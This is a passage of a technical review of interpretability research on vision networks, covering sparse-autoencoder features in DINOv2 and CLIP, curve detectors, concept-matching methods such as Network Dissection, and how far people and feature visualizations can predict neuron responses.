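The features used for segmentation, the task of labelling every patch or pixel with what it belongs to, are far more familiar. On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, the 50 most important directions were all active along the outlines of objects, such as animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Engineers had been building boundary detectors for decades, so these features were already anticipated and named. The new finding is that a network trained without any outlines learned so many of them.

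The team based this description on inspecting examples. They also measured overlaps among the 100 most important directions for segmentation and found these directions more alike than randomly chosen ones. That is evidence that the directions form a family, but it doesn't show that the family detects boundaries. According to the conference abstract, segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors, but a list of the top 50 directions out of 32,000 can't establish that.

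For depth, the team went beyond inspection. They trained a simple classifier on NYU Depth, a set of indoor scenes with measured distances, and took the 100 directions that mattered most to it. They then altered pictures in five ways and recorded how each direction's activation changed. The alterations were blurring the whole picture, median filtering (replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which suppresses shadows), keeping only the fine detail, softly enhancing edges and warping the geometry. Three groups emerged:

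| Cue | What activates the features | Alterations that affect them most |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | lines that converge with distance | warping, keeping only fine detail |
| Shadow | soft shading and cast shadows | median filtering |
| Frequency transitions | abrupt changes between fine and smooth texture | blurring, median filtering |

Fel and colleagues liken the frequency transitions to high-low frequency detectors and to the two-part cells that Ding and colleagues found in mice. If the comparison holds, the cue appears in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, as well as in convolutional networks trained to classify. The architecture and the labels are then less likely to be its cause, but the blurred backgrounds in photographs could still be, since DINOv2 also learned from photographs. The comparison is looser than those between convolutional networks because the team did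 not report drawing tuning curves for these directions or tracing their weights. Unlike the detectors in InceptionV1, the directions may not respond to only one side of a border.

The three groups are also less distinct than the table suggests. The researchers identified them on a UMAP plot, a flat map that keeps similar items close together but can distort larger distances. Median filtering affects two of the groups, as expected, since it removes fine texture along with shadows. According to the paper, many of the directions respond to a mixture of cues, and Fel and colleagues say in a blog post about the work that most do.

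All three cues are familiar from research on human vision, so directions that respond to only one of them are anticipated and easy to name. A direction that combines shading with converging lines in a fixed proportion has no short name, and no designer is likely to have listed it, but a list of the cues it combines may still describe it. The perturbation test helps by measuring how much each alteration changes a direction's activation, which people could not judge reliably from example pictures.

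### Features found only on the registers

To find out whether some directions belong to particular tokens, the team averaged each direction's activation at each of the 261 tokens over 1.4 million images. They summarised how evenly it was spread by its entropy:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the direction's total activation at token *t*. A direction that is active at only one token has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active at four tokens has an entropy of 2, and one that is equally active at all 261 has an entropy of about 8.

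Most directions were spread widely across the picture, but some were active only in one part, such as the left side. One direction was active only on the class token, and it was active there for every image, so it seems to identify that token. Hundreds of others were active only on the registers.

Fel and colleagues found that the images that activated these register-only directions shared a type of lighting, motion blur, the rippled reflections that water casts, an artistic style, wide-angle lens distortion or a shallow depth of field, but few objects. The shared properties belong to the whole picture and often come from the camera. A search through patches would have missed them, since the directions are not active on any patch.

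People can see all of these properties, and photographers have words for them. The features are unanticipated in a limited sense. Engineers knew about blur and lighting but usually treated them as nuisances to remove, as HOG does when it rescales its histograms. It was much harder to predict that a network trained without labels would learn hundreds of features for such properties, separate from its features for objects.

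The evidence for what these features mean is weaker than for the depth cues. The team calculated the number of register-only directions but described them by looking at selected examples. Images with motion blur often show sport or traffic, so a feature that seems to respond to blur might instead respond to fast-moving subjects. The team could have checked this by adding blur to sharp photographs, much as they altered pictures in the depth experiment, but they reported no such test for the registers.

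### How well does DINOv2 fit the sparse model?

Fel and colleagues took the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption, but their dictionary fits it only partly. Most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, as the hypothesis requires. But more pairs overlap strongly than in a random set, and training moved the dictionary further from an even spread. Three directions, which mark whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture, are active throughout the dataset. This conflicts with the idea that each feature is rarely present.

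Some directions come in nearly opposite pairs, such as vertical and horizontal lines, white and black shirts, or a person on the left and a person on the right. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also stored features in opposite pairs, but those features had no meanings that could be opposite. Opposite directions cancel out when both features are present, so they suit properties that exclude each other. The pairs also affect how features should be counted, because strengths in this dictionary cannot be negative and a single scale from white to black therefore takes up two of the 32,000 entries.

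The team proposes an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a set of landmarks. A token for a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. A feature would then be a landmark or the region around it, and moving further in the same direction would eventually lead to activations unlike any the network normally produces. This is plausible for a transformer because each attention head outputs a weighted average and the network adds the outputs of several heads.

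The evidence for this hypothesis is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, weighted averages of about ten landmarks per image reproduced the tokens at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. But they chose new landmarks for every image, while the sparse autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all of them. They also proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the activations of a single layer are generally not enough to identify the landmarks behind them, because different sets of landmarks can produce the same activations.

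## Are the unnamed directions in the network, or made by the method?

A dictionary can reproduce a network's activations accurately and still divide them up in a way that the network does not. For example, an activation of (3, 4) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both descriptions are exact, and the numbers alone don't show whether the network stored two features or one. Researchers therefore need evidence that the network uses an unnamed direction before they treat it as an unfamiliar concept, because the direction may only reflect how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divided the activations.

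### Two runs, two dictionaries

The plainest reason for doubt is that repeating the training changes the result. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, start from a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose: SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries when only their random starting values differ. To measure the difference, researchers pair the directions of two dictionaries one to one and average the similarity of the pairs:

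consistency = (1/m) Σ_j cos(d_j, d′_π(j))

Here m is the number of directions, and π is the pairing that gives the highest total. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Choi and colleagues trained six existing kinds of SAE on four networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, running each combination of dictionary size and sparsity three times. On CLIP, only about 4,000 of a standard SAE's 12,288 directions recurred across runs with a similarity above 0.7. In the examples they selected, directions that did not recur responded to unrelated images. Some directions that look inexpressible may therefore be artifacts of a particular training run.

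The team suspected the encoder. It estimates the strengths in one step and is often slightly wrong, so the dictionary learns from its errors. Their alternative, ConSDL, returns to Olshausen and Field's slower search for the best strengths. It also penalises directions that are active together and nearly identical. They first tested it on artificial activations, each built from about 60 known directions. One common type of SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly when there were 3,072 of them (a similarity of 0.98), but hardly at all when there were 12,288 (0.18). ConSDL was close to perfect in all 16 settings. On the real networks it averaged 0.84, and about 9,000 of its 12,288 directions for CLIP recurred.

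Much of the instability therefore comes from how people train SAEs. But a consistent dictionary isn't necessarily correct, because the same error could occur in every run. Choi and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy rose together in the artificial data, with a correlation of 0.90, but they caution that one does not establish the other. On CLIP, removing the penalty on near-duplicates raised the consistency score from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the directions were then near-copies of others.

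Archetypal SAEs try to solve the same problem with the rule behind the DINOv2 dictionary, that every direction must be a weighted average of real activations:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1

This rule keeps training from placing directions where no image produces activations, and it makes dictionaries more consistent, but it can't show that the network uses the directions. For example, the midpoint between a typical cat activation and a typical car activation satisfies the rule whether or not the network has a feature for "cat or car".

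### Could an untrained network look just as sensible?

A direction can also look meaningful because the images are meaningful, regardless of what the network does with them. Olshausen and Field's program found edges without any network, and LeCun and colleagues' random filters did almost as well as learned ones on Caltech-101. Similar photographs produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so an SAE trained on those activations could well find directions whose top images share an obvious theme.

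A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that training created the feature. The natural control is to train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the network with random weights, then ask people to interpret the features from both networks without knowing which network each came from. Chen and Bonner made a similar comparison of trained and untrained networks, but used brain scans instead of people's interpretations. The concern applies less to "Elsewhere" features, because it is hard to see how random weights would make a feature fire on a patch of grass in response to one kind of animal elsewhere in the picture.

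### One retriever feature or six?

The number of features found also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 3,072 directions, ConSDL found one for golden retrievers in CLIP. With 12,288, it found six similar ones, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two standard SAEs kept a single, almost unchanged retriever direction at both sizes. The network was the same throughout, so neither count alone establishes how many retriever features CLIP has.

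Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a fixed list of true features. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from one long list, a small dictionary should recover the most common directions, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. A small dictionary may also fuse features that usually occur together, such as a tree and the pavement beside it. A larger dictionary should separate the two, because the fused feature is a poor fit for images where a tree appears alone.

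They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually far fewer. Some features that split as the dictionary grew came back at larger sizes. One of these, for the initial letter "a", was no longer lost when the smaller dictionaries could use more directions at once, so its splitting seems to have come from too tight a limit on how many they could use.

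These results are about text, and a sizeable minority of directions had no match. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, so a direction that fails to recur may be a rare feature rather than an error. An unfamiliar feature could easily be a rare one, so its failure to recur doesn't clearly show whether it is in the network or made by the method.

A different explanation is that some features are manifolds, meaning smooth and often curved sets of activations, rather than single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts stored this way. Suppose a layer stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that the possible activations form a ring. One SAE might cover the ring with four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, while another might use 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. If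 every angle is equally common, both SAEs do equally well, yet each direction in one has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the closest direction in the other. Someone trying to name the direction at 45 degrees would be naming an arbitrary slice of the ring.

Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curves. When they moved an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output changed gradually, so the model uses position on the curve. SAEs captured these curves untidily, with some directions covering narrow stretches and others duplicating them. This would also explain why changing one SAE feature often controls a model poorly. For example, adding (1, 0) to the point (0, 1) on the ring gives (1, 1), which lies outside the ring and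 doesn't represent any angle.

### Three readings of the same curves

InceptionV1's curve detectors are useful for comparing these views because researchers can draw a curve at any angle and record the response. The layer mixed3b contains ten well-studied curve neurons. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and progressively less as the curve turns away from it, largely regardless of colour and brightness. Together they cover most orientations, but with gaps. Some other neurons respond to curves at two very different orientations.

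In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, some SAE directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The SAE also split neuron 359, which responds to two curves, into two directions for single curves and a third that still responded to both. Raising the penalty for using many directions weakened the third direction and strengthened the other two. This supports the suspicion that the remaining double-curve direction was a failure of the SAE, but it also means that a setting chosen by the researcher affected which features appeared. The paper is, by its own description, a very early report, and its evidence consists of examples. It also covered only one branch of mixed3b, and later experiments showed that many features spread across branches.

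According to Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, the neurons and the SAE directions are both slices of one continuous manifold. Their method relies on block sparsity. An ordinary SAE limits how many directions are active at once. A block-sparse version sorts the directions into blocks of *b* and limits how many blocks are active, while the directions within an active block can combine freely:

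strength of block g = √(z_g1² + … + z_gb²)

â = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the k strongest blocks

D_g contains the directions in block *g*, and z_g gives their strengths, which can be negative. On the ring, one block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is enough. The block's strength is 1 at every angle, which indicates that the feature is present, and the two numbers in z_g give the angle. The block works equally well if both directions are rotated together, so neither needs a meaning of its own. Someone who examined them separately could report two unnamed features when there is only one familiar quantity, the angle.

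The team trained such a method on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions. A single block responded to curves at every orientation. They then turned an artificial curve through a full circle and separated the block's varying output into waves, or Fourier modes:

m(θ) = Σ_ω (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ)

where ω is the number of times the wave repeats in one full turn. Three modes accounted for 89% of the variation:

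| Repeats per turn | Share of variation | What the mode records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | the full orientation, including which way the curve bulges |
| 2 | 18% | orientation, but with the same value after a half turn |
| 3 | 12% | orientation, but with the same value after a third of a turn |

Fourier modes can describe any response, including noise, so the team needed a comparison. They kept only the first mode in the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then held 0.04% of the variation each, compared with 26% and 17% in InceptionV1's raw response to the curves, before the block had processed it. The network therefore produces these modes, and the block, if anything, weakens them. Few other unnamed directions have been shown this directly to come from the network.

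Tuned neurons produce higher modes automatically, so the presence of these modes doesn't show that the network works with a manifold instead of neurons. A neuron that responds as max(0, cos θ), for instance, puts about 84% of its variation into the first mode and 15% into the second, and one with a narrower peak puts more into the higher modes. The neurons and the manifold may be two descriptions of the same activations, and choosing between them would require finding out what later layers use. There is a good case for the neurons, since the weights into the next layer attach to them and Olah and colleagues' hand-built curve detectors consist of neurons. The manifold is the simpler description, and it explains why a larger SAE would keep finding new curve directions, none of which would be a new feature.

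Curves themselves are anticipated, named and easy to see. The second mode has no everyday name, but the formula expresses it exactly.

### How many dimensions does a feature have?

Fel and colleagues next applied block sparsity to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. To compare blocks with single directions, they calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy:

bits = log₂ C(G, k) + code + residual + dictionary

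C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* active blocks from *G*. The other terms count the bits for the strengths, for whatever the blocks fail to reproduce, and for the dictionary, whose bits are divided across the whole dataset. Using blocks reduces the first term. Choosing two of eight separate directions allows 28 combinations and takes 4.8 bits, while choosing one of four fixed pairs takes 2. Larger blocks increase the second term because each one needs more numbers.

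One variant, which keeps the directions within a block at right angles to each other, gave the shortest description with blocks of two to four directions. For another variant, the best size was between one and three, so the case against single directions is not overwhelming. The team trusts the general trend more than any exact size.

They also measured how much of its space each block used. The average block had 16 directions available but occupied only two to four dimensions by a measure called stable rank, and the paper concludes that DINOv3's concepts typically have that many dimensions. But stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, another measure in the paper, two of the three variants used roughly ten of the 16. "About three" dimensions is a fair description of the main variation within a concept, but perhaps not of all of it.

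If features have several dimensions, some unnamed directions could be fragments of features that have ordinary names. One DINOv3 block covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and synthetic images made for points along it change smoothly from leaves to florets. A direction partway between the two would be hard to label on its own.

Part of the evidence for the method is circular. Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known features, half of them single directions and half shapes such as circles, spheres and rings, with four present at a time. The blocks reproduced 93 to 97% of the variation in individual features, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE. But they generated the data by adding up points from a few low-dimensional shapes, which is how the method assumes networks build their activations. The test therefore shows that the method works if the assumption is true, but not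 whether it is true of DINOv3.

The lighting experiment doesn't have this weakness. The team rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a cow and a teapot, while moving a virtual sun around and above them. They searched for blocks that changed with the light on every model. Two stood out, one for the amount of sunlight reaching the object and one for the amount of cast shadow, both of which are easy to see and name. The sunlight block's strength followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. This is better evidence than the example images behind DINOv2's register features, because the light changed while the object stayed the same. But the team picked the two blocks out of thousands because they matched the lighting, so a test on new scenes would be stronger evidence still.

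None of this shows that the network uses the blocks. To test that, researchers have to change a feature and see what happens, as Schwettmann and colleagues did when they removed neurons from GPT-J. Fel and colleagues did this with SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They asked for a pretzel and, during four steps of generation, held the pretzel block at various settings taken from activations that real images of pretzels had produced. The pretzel changed with the setting. Blocks for hats, men and coffee worked similarly, and nearby settings gave similar pictures.

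In these last three cases, the team laid the settings out on a grid whose axes had no clear meaning. These axes may not correspond to inexpressible features that affect what the model draws, because they came from a map that the researchers had fitted to the block, and a different map would have had different axes. The experiment provides good evidence that SDXL uses the block as a whole, but little evidence about any particular direction in it.

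### What SAEs assume about neighbouring patches

In October 2026, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues argued in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that SAEs break up visual features for a simpler reason. An SAE for a vision transformer treats every patch separately, so shuffling a picture's patch activations would not change the SAE's total error or penalty. Yet objects and surfaces usually extend over several patches, and the team showed that a patch's real neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same picture do. Because training does not reward an SAE for treating neighbouring patches alike, a feature for grass may miss parts of a lawn, and several other features may each cover a piece of it.

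Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code for each patch into a smooth part *s* and a local part *r*. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone and uses the local part for what remains. Training then adds a penalty that includes

Σ w_ij (‖s_i − s_j‖² − ‖r_i − r_j‖²)

over pairs of neighbouring patches, where w_ij is the weight of each pair. The penalty falls when neighbours have similar smooth parts and different local parts. A further term stops the local parts from growing without limit.

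The team deliberately generated its artificial data by a different process from the one the method assumes. This makes the test fairer than the one for blocks, although the data still consisted of smooth regions and small local spots. Spatial-SAE recovered the known features better than the matching ordinary SAE in 96% of comparisons on average. On DINOv2, the team looked for the single feature that best detected each labelled category. With one common type of SAE, these features reached 57.5% of the score of a classifier trained for the purpose, and the spatial version raised this to 65.4%.

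The smoothing usually made the reconstruction less accurate, mainly in detail that changes from one patch to the next. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they think that concepts do not lie in such detail. That assumption is reasonable for grass and staircases but risky in a search for unfamiliar features. The team compared its features with regions that people had outlined and had a language model rate them. Features that fill an area neatly score better on both tests. A feature that the network uses on scattered patches would score badly, and the smoothing might remove it. Some of the gain in readability could come from the method's bias towards the kind of region people would draw.

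The research is also less independent than you might think from the number of papers, because Thomas Fel is an author of the archetypal, manifold, block-sparse and spatial work and of the DINOv2 dictionary. ConSDL and the tests on text came from other groups.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Doubts about SAEs grew after they did badly at practical tasks, mostly in language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the main results in *Position*. One team found that on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. Another team tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training were also both better than an SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. A third team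 found SAEs disappointing for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In response to the results on detection and control, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues note that in all these tasks someone had named the concept beforehand. An SAE is of little use for a known concept, because a researcher can train a classifier instead, and the SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation and normally contains less. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. In one study, researchers used an SAE to find out what makes people click on headlines, and its suggestions held up more often than those from other methods. In another, a language model had just written a line ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line,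 was already active. Nobody would have known to train a classifier for that word at that point, and the researchers supported the finding with further experiments in which they intervened on the model.

In this argument, "unknown" means that the researcher could not have specified the concept in advance. The concept may be ordinary once someone sees it, as rabbits are. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language, so an unknown concept is unanticipated in the sense used here but can still be put into words. This lets them avoid most of the doubts about SAEs. Once a direction has suggested "headlines about protest", a researcher can label the headlines by hand, test the idea and ignore the direction from then on, so it no longer matters whether another training run would have found the same direction.

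If nobody can describe a direction, researchers can't label new images for it without going back to the SAE. They instead have to show that the direction recurs across runs and that changing it alters what the network does.

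## How much of what vision networks use can be put into words?

Researchers have tried to measure this in three main ways. They count the neurons that match a fixed list of concepts, test whether names and example pictures predict a neuron's responses, and check how accurate a classifier remains when it may use only named concepts. The results differ widely. In one network, little more than a third of the neurons matched a concept on a list of over a thousand. Yet by 2024 a classifier restricted to named concepts lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. That classifier would have been just as accurate with the wrong names, so its accuracy is not strong evidence that words cover nearly everything vision networks use.

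### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with 1,197 concepts that people had labelled in photographs, mostly pixel by pixel. The list covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and treats those positions as the neuron's region. It then compares this region with the region for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

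IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels across the collection, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The score is 300 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 300), or 0.11. The team called a neuron a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, so this one would count as a lamp detector.

The cutoff is lenient. If the neuron and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough to pass, even though more than 90% of the neuron's region lies outside the concept. But 77 is still about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance. The test is too strict for very common concepts. If a fifth of all pixels were black, a neuron that responded only to black could score at most 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025, and would fail.

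To see what the list missed, the team compared its labels with people's descriptions of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. As Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, three people wrote a short phrase for each neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Other people judged whether the phrase fitted, and a neuron counted as interpretable if it did. Raters then judged the program's labels for the interpretable neurons. Multiplying the two results gives the share of all neurons with a fitting label from the list:

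| Layer | Neurons | People could describe | List's label fitted, among these | List's label fitted, among all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% | 54% |

Over the whole network, people could describe 64% of the neurons, and the list supplied a fitting label for about 37%.

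The first layer has the lowest score, although its neurons, mostly edge and stripe detectors, are the easiest to explain. The list has no entry for "edge at 40 degrees", and someone looking at small patches of photographs may not think to describe them that way. Raters described 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in this layer as colours and 19 as textures. High-low frequency detectors would also have gone unmatched, because the list has no concept for a border between fine and smooth texture. A neuron that matches nothing on the list may still detect something that can be put into words, or even something that people anticipated.

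A match can also overstate how well a word describes a neuron. One neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. "Jet" is a reasonable label for its strongest responses, but "white ellipsoid" is probably closer to what it measures. The program labeled another neuron "crosswalk", while people had described it as "horizontal lines".

The low cutoff alone doesn't explain the matches, though. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 directions in the last convolutional layer, which preserves all the information in it, and repeated the test. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. If random directions matched concepts as well as the original ones, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013, the number should have stayed about the same.

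Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, a larger scene classifier, with 1,825 concepts. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several neurons can match the same concept, so this total of 93 doesn't show how many neurons went unmatched. One neuron located aeroplanes with a modest IoU of 0.09, although no training label referred to them. A threshold on its activation still separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

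The team also switched neurons off. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing. In general, the neurons that mattered to many categories matched concepts best, and those that mattered to one category or none matched worst. Counting unmatched neurons may therefore overstate how much of what the network uses is hard to name. Mahner and colleagues found no such advantage for readable dimensions, but they measured contributions to similarities between images, while Bau and colleagues measured lost accuracy.

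### The same test for SAE directions

Matching one neuron to one concept misses anything the network spreads over several neurons. *Net2Vec* (2018) examined combinations of filters for this reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number computed from the input, so researchers can test the directions in a sparse autoencoder the same way they test neurons.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for up to three directions that were active in the right images, and scored them with

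F1 = 2 × correct activations / (all activations + all images with the attribute)

Suppose 60 birds have striped breasts. A direction that is active for 40 birds, 30 of them striped, scores 2 × 30 / (40 + 60) = 0.6. If a second direction adds 20 more striped birds and 5 others, the pair scores 2 × 50 / (65 + 60) = 0.8. Groups of directions consistently matched attributes better than single directions, so SAEs often split an attribute that people treat as one thing.

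All the SAEs still did much worse than simple classifiers trained on the same activations. The activations contain the information about these attributes, but the SAEs recover only part of it as separate directions. Because these attributes have names, this shortfall is not evidence that the networks use concepts without names.

Klotz and colleagues then checked the matches by editing pictures. They used an image generator to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and recorded whether the matched directions switched on or off as they should. They tested 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. With one common type of SAE trained on CLIP's activations for birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. More directions mean more chances of a coincidental match, and even untrained SAEs matched the labels better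 when they were larger.

In some of the errors, the name was plausible but slightly wrong. The top four images for the direction that best matched "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and a ball was clearly visible in only two. Directions matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts. "Tennis" and "orange" would have been better names, and both are ordinary words.

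The test starts with the attributes and looks for directions that match them, so it doesn't count directions that match none of the attributes. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of these may represent low-level or background properties, which they leave for future work.

### A program that always finds a word

Other methods don't need a list of labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for thousands of words and picks the word whose scores match best. MILAN writes a short phrase, favouring phrases that fit the neuron's top-activating images much better than they fit images in general. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, writes descriptions and tests them by editing and generating images. These methods can offer more words than people could label by hand, but getting a word or phrase for a neuron doesn't show that the neuron has a describable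 feature.

The problem is easiest to see in *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an SAE on CLIP's image outputs, then compared each direction p with CLIP's text output T(v) for each of the 20,000 most frequent English words:

name = the word v with the highest cos(p, T(v))

Some word always scores highest, even when every word fits badly. When the team removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two directions for bridges became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. Someone who saw only the new names might conclude that the network had features for two European capitals. When the team added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the names became more precise than the original ones.

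Rao and colleagues asked people whether each direction's top images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. Directions close to their assigned word scored highest on both questions. Many of those far from any word seemed to have no consistent theme. A third group had a clear theme but a poor name. These are the best examples of features that are unnamed but expressible, because the vocabulary contained only single words and a person could describe the theme with a phrase. Directions without a visible theme could reflect an inexpressible feature, a mixture of several features, or a flaw in the SAE, and the study doesn't show which.

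A good name can also have exceptions that don't show up in the top images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that absorption systematically disrupted the relation between general and specific features in vision SAEs. Absorption occurs when a general feature doesn't respond while a more specific one is active. For example, a "tennis" direction might respond to courts and players but not to pictures where a "tennis racket" direction is active. An accurate description would then be "tennis, except where a more specific direction is active", which is harder to guess from examples.

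### Can people predict a neuron's response?

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and others that activated it least. They then asked which of two new photographs activated the neuron more.

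With synthetic feature visualizations, people were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs they were right 92% of the time, and they answered faster and more confidently. Accuracy fell to 65% when they saw only one synthetic image and 73% when they saw only one photograph. Experts did no better than other people, and neurons researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. The samples were small, with 10 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

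Someone can match two pictures by eye without being able to say what they share, so these scores show that people can see many of the features, but only suggest that they can describe them in words. The test was also deliberately easy, because the new photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger version, with 767 neurons from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. People who saw ordinary photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time. They did no better with larger networks or networks trained on more data, and they did slightly worse with newer designs such as the vision transformer than with GoogLeNet.

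For two of the networks, the team then made the task harder. They took the new, strongly activating photographs from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top, and the weakly activating ones from a similarly less extreme point. Even this small change reduced accuracy sharply, and people who relied on feature visualizations did little better than chance. Neurons that were easy to predict in the first task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

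A person who can recognise a neuron's strongest responses may therefore understand little of its ordinary behaviour, as with CLIP's Africa neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might activate the neurons for a different reason, but the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of two distinct groups. Scores could also have dropped because photographs with similar activations are hard to rank even for someone who knows exactly what the neuron measures, just as it is hard to say which of two nearly equal lines is longer. To test this, researchers could give people a neuron with a known formula, such as an edge detector, and see how far their scores fell.

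### How far to trust feature visualization

People do worse with synthetic pictures partly because these may activate a neuron by an unusual route. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that this can be done on purpose. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that told photographs from visualizations 99.49% of the time, and used it to switch between two neurons. A unit that responded to feathers in photographs then produced a visualization of a doughnut. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

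They then tested the ordinary, unaltered network. For each category, they compared how the layers responded to a visualization of the category's output and to photographs of it:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the similarity between the visualization's activations and those of the photographs, s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different categories. A good visualization of a cat should score near 1. Scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the visualization resembled cat photographs about as little as photographs of aeroplanes did.

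Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images activate a neuron most and least isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of its response to any other image, unless researchers already know a good deal about the neuron. For example, the functions x and x¹⁰ both increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Someone who knew only the endpoints couldn't tell whether the response at x = 0.8 was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

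This proof concerns guarantees, and the 82% success rate shows that visualizations often help in practice. The layer comparison also used only visualizations of the network's final outputs, which pass through every layer, while a picture made for an early neuron passes through only a few. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to find hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them. Schubert and colleagues' account of high-low frequency detectors meets that standard, since it also includes photographs, tuning curves and weights. A claim that a neuron's feature can't be put into words doesn't meet it if the only evidence is a strange-looking visualization.

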